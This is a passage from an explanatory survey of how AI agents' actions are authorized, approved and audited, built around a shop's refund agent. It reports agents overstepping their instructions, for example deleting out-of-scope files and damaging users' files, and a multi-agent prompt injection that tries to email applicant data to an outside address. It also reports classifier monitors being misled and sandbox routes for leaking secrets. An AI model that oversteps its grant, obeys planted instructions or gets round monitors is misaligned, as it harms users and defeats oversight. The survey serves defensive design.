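The protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three agents that each used CaMeL. A user asked the team to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent handled the database text as data, but then put the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its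 planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner gets an instruction such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and its program handles the content without showing it to the planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the attacks that succeeded without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% succeeded) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%), while none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The team warns that the attacks did not adapt to the model, so GPT-5.5 may be less secure than this result suggests. The tests also used no policies on the data itself, such as the rule about the customer's address.

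*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how information moves through agents, identifies further flaws in CaMeL. One is that CaMeL's software can label a value as trusted even though untrusted text determined it. For example, a program might set a refund to $80 and lower it to $20 if a complaint describes slight damage. If the complaint describes severe damage, the refund stays at $80, and the software can still label that amount as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

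Fixing the plan early also prevents the agent from completing some tasks. These tasks need a step that becomes apparent only after the agent has read something, and a CaMeL agent cannot add that step to its plan. This caused most of the failures on legitimate tasks in the multi-CaMeL tests. The drop in completed tasks was generally smaller with stronger models, which may be better at writing programs that allow for several outcomes.

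### Checking the whole plan

When a plan is written as a program, other software can examine it before any of it runs. CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take, then uses a model checker, a tool that searches every path for a violation. Its rules can cover the sequence of actions and whether required actions happen at all. For example, the shop could require that whenever the agent cancels an order for a broken lamp, it later refunds or replaces the lamp. A check on each call could not enforce this, because if the agent never makes the refund or replacement call, there is no call to check.

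Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent that responds to security alerts, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer. They wrote one unsafe plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the result shows a difference in what the two can check but is little evidence of how often that difference matters. CaMeLoT also returns the path that breaks the rule, which the planning model can use to repair the plan before the agent wastes any work.

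Some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, are available only while the program runs. CaMeLoT could fully cover 22 of the 28 CaMeL security policies that the team rewrote as rules for plans, so it still relies on CaMeL's checks at each call. It also simplifies loops, which may lead it to reject a safe plan. Even when a plan includes ordering a replacement lamp, the order may still fail.

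### Narrowing the task

A simpler defense against prompt injection is to limit what the agent can do with its access. Before Muruaga's agent starts, the person who sets the task lists the resources and kinds of action the task should involve, and the agent cannot change the list. Such a list, like the token that named the forty orders in the queue, blocks a refund on any other order, even if the model obeys a hidden instruction to issue one.

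To test the system without relying on a model's judgment, Muruaga inserted an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. With the task list and the other checks in place, the share of destructive attacks that succeeded fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. For attacks that changed or created records, such as calendar entries, it fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used the same kind of action as the task. For example, an agent that had to write something for its user could also write the attacker's calendar entry.

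The shop can combine all three methods. A task list takes the least work when the orders are known in advance, and it works with agents that choose each step as they go. CaMeL and CaMeLoT need the agent to commit to a program, but CaMeL can catch a false address on a permitted order, and CaMeLoT can catch a missing replacement.

### What a tool's name leaves out

A rule about a tool relies on its author's understanding of what the tool does, which can become outdated. For example, a summarising tool might start sending documents to an outside company for processing. Zhou and Zhang note that the tool's name and arguments can stay the same when this happens. The old permission then allows a disclosure that nobody approved.

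They suggest an effect contract, which lists what a tool may read, whom it may send data to and what it may change. In Wei and Xiong's version, the service's operator, or an auditor it has authorized, signs the contract for one version of the service, and the system refuses calls to any version without a contract. A contract that lists too many effects blocks legitimate work, and the system allows any effect the contract omits. Outsiders often cannot inspect how a service works, so they may be unable to confirm that its contract is complete.

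Other effects never reach the check. If a permitted tool starts another program, that program may open files or network connections without making a tool call. *CONTINUITY* (2026) makes the related point that tracking where a value came from does not by itself ensure a check everywhere data can leave the system.

Isolation deals with these paths by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system, or a layer beneath it, limits the files, network addresses and other resources a program can use. The limits also apply to any program the agent starts. According to Uchibeke, the chipmaker NVIDIA recommends isolation because an application cannot monitor what happens after it hands control to another program.

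A sandbox that lets the agent contact the payment service usually cannot distinguish an $80 refund from a $500 one. An authorization check can compare the amount with the limit, but it cannot contain a program that bypasses it. The shop can address both weaknesses by keeping the payment credential outside the sandbox, in the component that checks refunds. A program inside the sandbox then has to go through the check to move money.

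### When the policy is wrong

A system can enforce every rule it has and still allow harm if a rule is missing. Muruaga proves that a list of forbidden pairs prevents every forbidden result, but only if it includes a pair for each one. Removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft in InjecAgent from zero to 39.9%. In the AgentDojo tests, four attacks deleted files because nobody had forbidden the combination of reading and deleting.

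Labels can be wrong too. On another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because two tools that export data were labelled as ordinary writing tools. The rule against reading private data and sending it outside would have covered both tools if the labels had been right. Muruaga suggests measuring what share of the known forbidden results a list covers. This helps to find gaps but cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought of.

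### Five tests in one model

Wei and Xiong combine many of these ideas in AGAC, short for Agentic Access Control. The model describes permissions as effects, such as paying $80 to a particular customer, and puts five tests around them:

| Test | Question in the shop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Does the shop allow this effect for this task, and have any required reviews taken place? | Ties permission to a purpose and a result, whatever the tool is called |
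| Plan | Could any step in the plan have an effect outside the grant? | Rejects an unsuitable plan before work starts |
| Delegation | Does a helper hold any permission that the agent above it lacked? | Stops authority from growing as agents pass it on |
| Flow | May this information go to this recipient? | Keeps restrictions attached to data, even in a summary |
| State | Is the grant still in force, and is there enough left in the budget? | Accounts for earlier actions, retries and revocations |

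The plan test is weaker than its name suggests. It collects the possible effects of every call and asks whether they all fall within the grant:

```
plan test:  effects(call 1) ∪ ... ∪ effects(call n) ⊆ granted effects
call test:  effects(call i) ⊆ granted effects, for every call i
```

For a given plan and set of contracts, these two conditions are equivalent. The plan test therefore catches no harmful combination that the call test would miss, though it finds problems earlier. It also does not check the order of the calls, so the shop would have to state separately that a return must come before its refund. AGAC relies on the flow test to stop the agent from emailing customer records, and on the state test to stop forty small refunds from exceeding the budget.

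Wei and Xiong prove five properties of the model. Delegation never adds authority. Untrusted text can influence which permitted effects occur but cannot make new ones permissible. If the contracts are accurate and every effect passes through a check, no effect falls outside the grant. Spending stays within a shared budget if reservations are indivisible and the system counts each operation once. Restrictions still apply as a request passes between systems, provided each system translates them without loss.

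These conditions are hard to meet. A single service outside the system leaves a gap in the checks, and neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, currently has standard fields for the labels that the last property needs. The proofs also don't cover whether the grant itself is right, so if the shop mistakenly allows refunds without returns, AGAC will enforce that mistake. Wei and Xiong compared 55 existing systems with the model and found none that covered all five tests, but they have not measured AGAC in a deployment, and they acknowledge that its overhead could keep people from using it.

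## What happens when a person must approve each action?

Many agents ask a person for approval before they act. The shop's software could pause every refund until the manager clicks "allow". She might notice something that no rule covers, such as a customer who has reported three broken lamps in a month. But she takes seconds to answer, while a software check takes milliseconds, and she may read the fortieth request less carefully than the first.

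In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. At that speed, a person would need about 26 minutes to review a task with 200 tool calls, while automated checks of 50 ms each would take 10 seconds. The real delay would be longer, because the participants were already watching the screen when each request appeared.

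### How closely people look

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They do object to some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

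To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, though some of it could arise because testers who click quickly get through more prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been.

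Yan's participants did much better, refusing 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's instructions. They had only 18 decisions to make, 7 of them about such actions, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Their answers depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

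Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem much more careful when approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to examine requests less closely. These findings rely on volunteers' reports of their own habits, but they fit older research on software warnings, which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

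Tired users also turn the prompts off. Bucci and colleagues describe this as a rational response to a system that asks about every action regardless of its consequences. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These users have in effect replaced approval of each action with a single broad grant.

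*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

### Replacing the prompts

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts because the agent can act inside it without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. OpenAI's coding agent Codex needs approval only for actions outside its sandbox, and a second model can now approve those instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second model, Auto-review, approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found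 a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it stopped to ask a person three times instead of 720.

A sandbox can still fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures at trust boundaries and on outbound network routes the sandbox allowed. For example, an agent allowed to contact a code-hosting site could also upload a password there.

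Claude Code's auto mode replaces approval prompts with a classifier, a model that labels proposed actions as acceptable or not. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands and most other actions go through it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, and the tools' results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass rechecks only those.

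The second pass makes auto mode less annoying but less safe. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's employees, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share allowed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as consent. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

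OpenAI reports similar error rates for Auto-review. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved and refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. It missed 116, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Having a person review everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment.

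Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

Independent tests on harder cases are much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, 128 tasks with deliberately unclear limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same tasks to compare three products. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The answer key permits the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request doesn't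 mention this limit.

Claude Code's checker approved 13 of its agent's 24 out-of-scope actions. Codex's checker approved 78 of 84, and the checker in Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, approved 28 of 35. The Codex and Qwen Code checkers blocked a larger share of authorized actions than of out-of-scope ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Stronger models did not reliably do better.

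The checkers often lacked the information they needed. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results contained the rule that made the action forbidden. Yang and colleagues added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and submitted the same actions again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
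|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The figures for the original requests come from a repeat of the test, and the checkers' answers varied between runs.)

In one run with the scope stated, Codex's checker wrongly approved 16 actions it had rated as poorly authorized, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

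Stating the scope in the request also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks this way, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they included every relevant limit, but real users may forget some.

Users may also be reluctant to commit to limits in advance. Yan asked another 35 people to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its instructions, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, this group blocked 40% of such actions, while people who had to approve each action blocked 59.6%. The study doesn't show why. Partway through, Yan also stopped assigning people to groups at random and put later recruits into the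 rules group.

In a third group, a model screened the actions first and sent all seven improper ones to the participants. The participants approved 46% of these, and better screening cannot prevent harm from an action that a person then approves.

### What the approval covers

Even if the manager reads every request closely, the software may do something other than what she approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of a flaw and its fix) from the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw.

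In 12 cases, the product did something that the approval did not cover. For example, a user could choose "Allow Always" for one exact command, but the product saved only the name of the program that the command ran. It could then run that program with different arguments without a new approval. In the shop, this would be as if the manager permanently allowed an $80 refund on order 5512 and the agent could then refund any amount on any order.

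In the other five cases, the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed. For example, one of the products would run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved the command to run it. Comparing the commands would not reveal the problem, because the command stays the same. The fix compares the script with a snapshot from the time of approval.

These advisories cannot show how often approvals fail, because Santos-Grueiro counted only flaws with a published fix and has no figure for approvals that worked. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, which may have had more flaws or just published more of them. The 12-to-5 split also does not show which kind of failure is more common in everyday use.

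Santos-Grueiro also tested how the LangChain toolkit handles approvals. Its approval feature pauses before a tool call until a person decides. Once the person approves, LangChain runs the call without checking whether the approval policy or the outside facts have changed in the meantime.

In the test, five models handled support tickets. After a model requested a change to a ticket, but before the tool ran, an owner's action removed the authority for that change. LangChain still applied all 28 changes that reached the approval step. In matching runs, an added check on current authority refused all 28. A more careful model would not have prevented the failures, because the models had no turn between the owner's action and the tool running.

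After these refusals, four of the five models read the ticket again in every run. They then made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones. Santos-Grueiro deliberately caused the loss of authority each time, so the result shows how LangChain behaves when this happens, not how often it happens.

### Designing an approval that holds

An approval prompt should show what the action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 file-damage reports.

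Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without looking closely. This may only be because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs. But even a careful person cannot judge what a script will do if they see only its name.

Once a person approves an action, the software should run only what they saw. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents ties each approval decision to one tool call and a fingerprint of its arguments, while LangChain matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in a list. The fingerprint must cover everything that affects the result. In the advisories, approved commands also ran in the wrong folder or on the wrong machine. Seven of the 17 fixes made the product record or display more of what the person was approving.

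An expiry time stops a forgotten approval from working days later, but it is weak protection on its own because a script can change within a minute of being approved. None of the 17 fixes relied on an expiry time. If approvals expire too quickly, the person has to answer the same question again.

A recheck just before an action takes effect catches changes that an expiry time misses, and the LangChain tests directly support this. The recheck should ignore irrelevant changes, since flagging them would only give the manager more prompts to click through.

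The software should ask only when the possible harm justifies the interruption. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to ask when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic has moved in the same direction by making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default on every plan in later versions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

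Asking the manager less often is unlikely to be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The shop should keep a fixed upper limit that the manager cannot waive with a click, decide refunds of up to $100 by rule, and ask her about larger ones. For the $500 sofa, the prompt could show the order, the amount, the card that will receive the money and the customer's earlier refunds. The payment service should check all four again before it pays.

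## What can an auditor learn afterwards?

A month after the fraud scare, the shop's auditor finds an $80 refund on order 5512. The payment service recorded it at 10:31, a minute after the manager withdrew the agent's permission. The auditor wants to know who requested the refund, on whose authority, with which arguments and under which version of the policy. The auditor also wants to know whether the authority was still current and whether the customer got the money.

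What an auditor can learn depends on what the shop's software saved at the time. With grant-time authorization, the authorization server logs the token and its revocation, and the payment service keeps an ordinary log of requests and payments. A decision log records each check. A joined record links the decision to the payment. The payment service can, for example, save the decision's number in the same transaction as the payment.

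| Question | Grant log and service logs | Decision log | Joined record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the request? | Whoever held the token | The agent that the check identified | The agent that the check identified |
| On whose authority? | The manager's, through the 10:00 grant | That of the person named in the check | That of the person named in the check |
| Which policy version? | None, only the token's scope | The version used, if the log includes it | The version used for this payment |
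| Which arguments? | Those the payment service received | Those the decision point received | Both, with evidence that they match |
| Was the authority current? | The auditor has to compare the times of revocation and payment | As far as the decision point knew at the check | As far as the payment service knew when it paid |
| Did the refund happen? | Yes, according to the payment service | Unknown | Yes, according to the payment service |

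Ordinary logs are better evidence than a decision log that money moved. But one token covered forty refunds and nobody decided on this refund separately, so the auditor can trace it only to the 10:00 grant.

Bucci and colleagues observe that records of authorization and records of execution usually sit in separate systems with nothing to link them. In one example they give, an AI agent and a person wrote a draft standard together and submitted it through GitHub without the approval of the responsible working group. One record listed a valid contributor and the other an unauthorized submission, but nothing connected the two.

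### Signed decisions and hash chains

The Open Agent Passport signs each decision its check reaches. APort's *Open Agent Passport v1.0* page gives an example:

| Field in the example | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|
| Decision number | What to search for in other logs |
| Allow: true | The check permitted the action |
| Expires in: 300 | How long the decision stays usable, presumably in seconds |
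| Assurance level: L2 | How thoroughly somebody verified the identity of the agent's owner |
| Passport fingerprint | Which version of the passport the check used |
| Signature and key number | Which key signed the decision |

The example contains no order number, amount, policy version or time. Uchibeke describes a fuller log entry that adds the tool, its arguments and the time, so the auditor would need that entry as well. The published algorithm lists the tool call, the passport, the decision and the reason as covered by the signature, but not the policy pack. If the policy changed that week, the auditor may need another source to learn which version applied.

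A valid signature proves that somebody with the registry's private key signed this exact content and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the content, including the recorded time, is true. The IETF's *APS* (2026), a draft for signed agent records from a different project, notes that the time in any record without a trusted time service is only the signer's claim. If a refund was made within a minute of a revocation, a slow clock could change the auditor's conclusion.

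Signatures also don't reveal a deleted entry, because the remaining entries still verify. A hash chain addresses this by including the previous entry's hash in the next one:

```
hash 1 = SHA-256(entry 1)
hash 2 = SHA-256(entry 2 + hash 1)
hash 3 = SHA-256(entry 3 + hash 2)
```

If somebody alters or removes entry 2 in a hash chain, entry 3's hash no longer matches, which reveals the change. *Audit chain design*, from the documentation of CapFence, a tool that logs agents' actions, combines a hash chain with signatures, which help to show who produced each entry.

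Somebody can cut off a chain's most recent entries, and the shorter chain still verifies. An operator who controls both the log and the signing key can rewrite the whole chain. The shop can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to somebody outside, such as its accountants, who can later check that the chain still contains it. The Open Agent Passport keeps a separate chain for each agent in a store that allows each entry to be written only once. With separate chains, the auditor also needs a list of all the agents, because a missing chain leaves no gap in the others.

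### Running the decision again

If the shop has saved everything that went into a decision, the auditor can run the check again and compare the results. *Faramesh* records the policy version, the decision, the time, the previous entry's hash, and fingerprints of the action and the system's state. In its example, an agent asks to send an email, and under version 12 of the policy a person has to decide whether to allow it. A replay with the same inputs gives the same result, but a replay with a stricter policy or a changed state refuses the email. The shop could replay the disputed refund under a proposed policy to find out whether that policy would have stopped it.

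An auditor needs the original inputs to replay a check. A 32-byte SHA-256 fingerprint can confirm that a saved copy matches the original, but nobody can reconstruct the original from it. The tests of *Faramesh* used states of 4 to 512 kilobytes. With a 64-kilobyte state, saving a new copy for each check in a 200-check task would take 12.8 megabytes. Storing only what changed could take much less.

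Some formats don't require enough information for a replay. The IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for signed records of MCP tool calls, requires the tool's name and the decision but not the policy's fingerprint. In a later version, the fingerprint of associated data, such as the tool's input, is optional too. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell which refund the check approved, even from a receipt that follows the format.

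Even a perfect replay only confirms that the software applied its policy to the information it had. If the decision point used a copy of the permissions from 10:29, every replay will approve the refund. The auditor must check the manager's own record of the withdrawal to learn whether the authority was current. This comparison is easier if each approval has a version number and the payment service saves the number it checked, because the auditor doesn't have to rely on two clocks agreeing to the second.

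### From "allow" to a payment

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out EBL-Core, a set of requirements for linking a decision to the action that follows. The paper describes EBL-Core as a conformance profile, meaning a list of properties that software must have to claim compatibility.

In their example, a company instructs an agent to transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to a named recipient. The agent proposes transferring 7,500. A root policy sets the 10,000 limit and requires evidence that the recipient is on an approved list and that the account holds enough money. A day-to-day policy lowers the limit to 9,000 and requires a record that enough people have approved. The day-to-day policy can add restrictions to the root policy but cannot remove any.

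The software then writes an Execution Release Contract. It contains fingerprints of the instruction, the exact transfer, the evidence and the surrounding facts, along with both policy versions, the decision and the reason for it. It also contains a fingerprint of the steps that led to the decision, so that another program can verify them. The contract doesn't give anyone the power to make the payment. That requires a single-use grant, which is issued separately, and the payment interface must use up the grant and make the transfer in one indivisible operation.

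Each record takes the auditor one step closer to the effect:

| Record | What it establishes | What may still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with the decision "allow" | The check permitted this exact transfer | Nobody issued a grant |
| An issued grant | The authority to make the transfer existed | The grant expired, or somebody revoked it, before use |
| A used grant | The interface accepted the grant for this transfer | An outside bank rejected the payment, or faulty software sent the wrong amount |
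| The bank's confirmation | The money arrived | The payment came by another route |

The last possibility matters even when the decision and the payment match. Suppose the check approves the agent's refund, the agent's program crashes, and an employee then pays the same $80 by hand. The log contains an "allow" and the bank statement contains a payment, but the approval didn't cause the payment. The auditor can conclude that the payment depended on the decision only if the payment service refuses every payment without a grant and records which grant it used. EBL-Core specifies how that interface should behave, but Wu and colleagues leave each company to block other ways of making payments.

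The link between the two records must also be secure. When the attacker described earlier attached a new request to a valid permission, an auditor who verified each signature would have found nothing wrong, because the system had signed the two documents separately and both were genuine. The single signature that fixed the problem lets an auditor detect such a mismatch. Bucci and colleagues add that it ensures anyone entitled to verify one document also has the other.

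EBL-Core could block legitimate actions because it requires the surrounding facts to be unchanged when the interface uses the grant. In the example, those facts include a version number for the whole ledger. If that number rises with every transaction, any other transfer made before the grant is used will invalidate it. Service-wide counters blocked harmless ticket updates in the same way in Santos-Grueiro's tests.

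The team tested a small version that handles only transfers and keeps its grants in memory. All 34 test decisions and 15 further checks, such as attempts to use an expired grant, gave the expected result. In each of 100 trials, the team sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100, it sent a revocation and a request to use the grant at the same time, and no transfer followed a revocation.

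A second program verified the decisions without calling the first. During development, the two disagreed about why a request with an empty target should fail, which shows the value of recomputing a decision. But the same team wrote both programs, which share the code that produces the fingerprints, so an error in that code could go unnoticed. The tests also don't show that EBL-Core works with a real bank.

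### Agents that act for other agents

Suppose the refund agent had asked a helper to issue the refund. The payment log might then record only the helper, which may have existed for a few seconds and kept no records of its own. To find out who was responsible, the auditor has to trace the request back through every agent to the manager. Knowing which agent acted is of limited use by itself because, as Bucci and colleagues point out, only the person or institution behind an agent can face consequences.

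OAuth's token exchange lets an agent swap one token for another when it passes on a job. The new token can include an "act" claim, which names the party acting on another's behalf. If the token is signed and other services can read it, they can see the delegation history in this claim, and the signature protects it from tampering. Bucci and colleagues overlook such tokens when they object that only the authorization server can read the history and that nothing protects it. The auditor still has to trust the server's account of the earlier steps, because the server writes the history. With ZCAP and UCAN, which sign a request and its delegation together, each delegation has its own signature, and authorized parties can check the whole chain themselves.

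Neither approach records delegation that happens outside it. If a tool passes its work to another program, the log attributes everything to the agent that called the tool. The first version of the Open Agent Passport does not model delegation, although Uchibeke plans to add this in the next version. When a chain of delegation is broken, Bucci and colleagues suggest borrowing the rule from human organisations that people are responsible for what their delegates do unless they can show that somebody else is.

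### Lost replies and missing entries

If the shop sends a refund request to the card company and gets no reply, the refund may or may not have gone through. The software should record the outcome as unknown, because "paid" or "failed" would be a guess, and add a second entry once the card company confirms what happened. Writing an entry before sending the request also helps, because a crash then leaves an unfinished entry for the auditor to follow up.

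Retries make the record harder to interpret. *Faramesh* gives repeated copies of a request the same decision and lets the action run only once. In its test, 64 workers sent a million copies of one request, and the action never ran twice. But if an order contained two broken lamps, two legitimate $80 refunds could have the same fingerprint. Each refund needs its own number so that the software and the auditor can tell a new refund from a retry.

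Other actions never reach the log. Because the Open Agent Passport saves its log entry only after it has replied, a crash in between could leave an action with no record. According to the *Decision records* documentation for ai-tool-guard, a library for checking tool calls, waiting for the log means a slow write delays every call, but without waiting, the agent can continue even though the write has failed. *Faramesh* took a median of 0.71 ms to record a decision, and 5% of its writes took longer than 3.18 ms, so waiting need not add much delay when the log is on the same machine.

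Default settings can lose far more. CortexDB's */v1/audit* page describes a hash-chained log of every policy decision, but warns that the database keeps the log only in memory unless the operator chooses a file to store it in. Restarting the server erases the log, and the default start-up messages don't mention this. The hash chain can't reveal the loss, because no later entry refers to the lost ones.

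The best way to find missing log entries is to compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps, such as the card company's list of refunds. The auditor can look for the decision behind each refund. If there isn't one, either the refund bypassed the check or the decision is missing from the log. The auditor can also find decisions with no matching refund, which may mean that the action failed or never started, or that its outcome is still unknown.

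### Proof without the details

An outside auditor may need to confirm that a refund met the policy without seeing the customer's details. A zero-knowledge proof makes this possible in principle. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, describe a prototype in which the agent proves three things:

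1. It knows the secret behind its public identity.
2. It knows a plan that matches a published fingerprint.
3. The plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy the policy.

The verifier receives only the identity, the fingerprint, a time, a number that prevents reuse, and the proof.

On a desktop computer, the agent took an average of 62 ms to prepare the inputs and 352 ms to produce the proof, and the verifier took 309 ms to check it. The proof was 805 bytes long. Run in sequence, these steps take about 0.7 seconds, which would add almost two and a half minutes to a task with 200 tool calls. Each measurement includes the time to start a program, so software that stays running should be faster. An agent could also prove its whole plan once, but then somebody has to check that its later actions follow the plan.

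The prototype may prove less than its description suggests. It expresses the statement as 531 arithmetic conditions, but a standard SHA-256 calculation alone needs tens of thousands, so the program probably computes the plan's fingerprint outside the proof. If so, the proof is tied to the fingerprint but doesn't show that the policy was tested on the plan with that fingerprint, and adding the calculation would make the proof slower.

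Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge several other limits. The public statement doesn't identify the policy version or include the surrounding facts, and changing the policy means rebuilding the proof system. Nobody has independently audited the design, and it depends on a trusted setup, an initial step after which anyone who kept the secrets could forge proofs. They also stress that the proof covers only the request and can't show that the agent then carried out that request rather than another.

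### What it costs to keep the evidence

A useful log can expose private information. The arguments of a refund may include a customer's name, address and complaint, and the people who maintain the log may have no other reason to see them. Storing a fingerprint in place of the arguments may not hide them. With forty orders and whole-dollar refunds up to $100, there are only 4,000 possible combinations, and a computer can quickly try them all. Mixing a secret random value into each fingerprint prevents this, as the prototype above does for the agent's identity.

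Hash chains also make it harder to delete personal data, because removing it from an old entry breaks the chain. The shop can store only the arguments' protected fingerprints in the chain and keep the arguments themselves elsewhere. If it later deletes a customer's arguments and the random value, an auditor can still verify the chain, but nobody can replay the decision that used those arguments.

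The auditor also depends on whoever runs the log. *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif's draft format for agents' logs, distinguishes recording by the agent's own system from recording by an independent one. A shop that keeps its own log could leave out an embarrassing refund. An outside recorder has less reason to omit it, but gets access to the shop's data and may miss actions that the shop never sends it.

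Some organisations must keep logs by law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require signatures, hash chains or a link between each decision and its effect, so an ordinary log may comply and still lack the information an auditor needs.

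Under the original timetable, these duties were to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company should check the current text for its date. The shop's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, but an agent that decided which customers could buy on credit might be.

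## Which actions should be checked when?

The shop's agent compares prices, looks up customers, writes emails and pays refunds. Rechecking the manager's instructions takes about the same effort before any of these actions, but it prevents far more harm before a refund than before a price comparison. Designers disagree about whether a system should treat all actions alike.

### Every action, or a narrow credential

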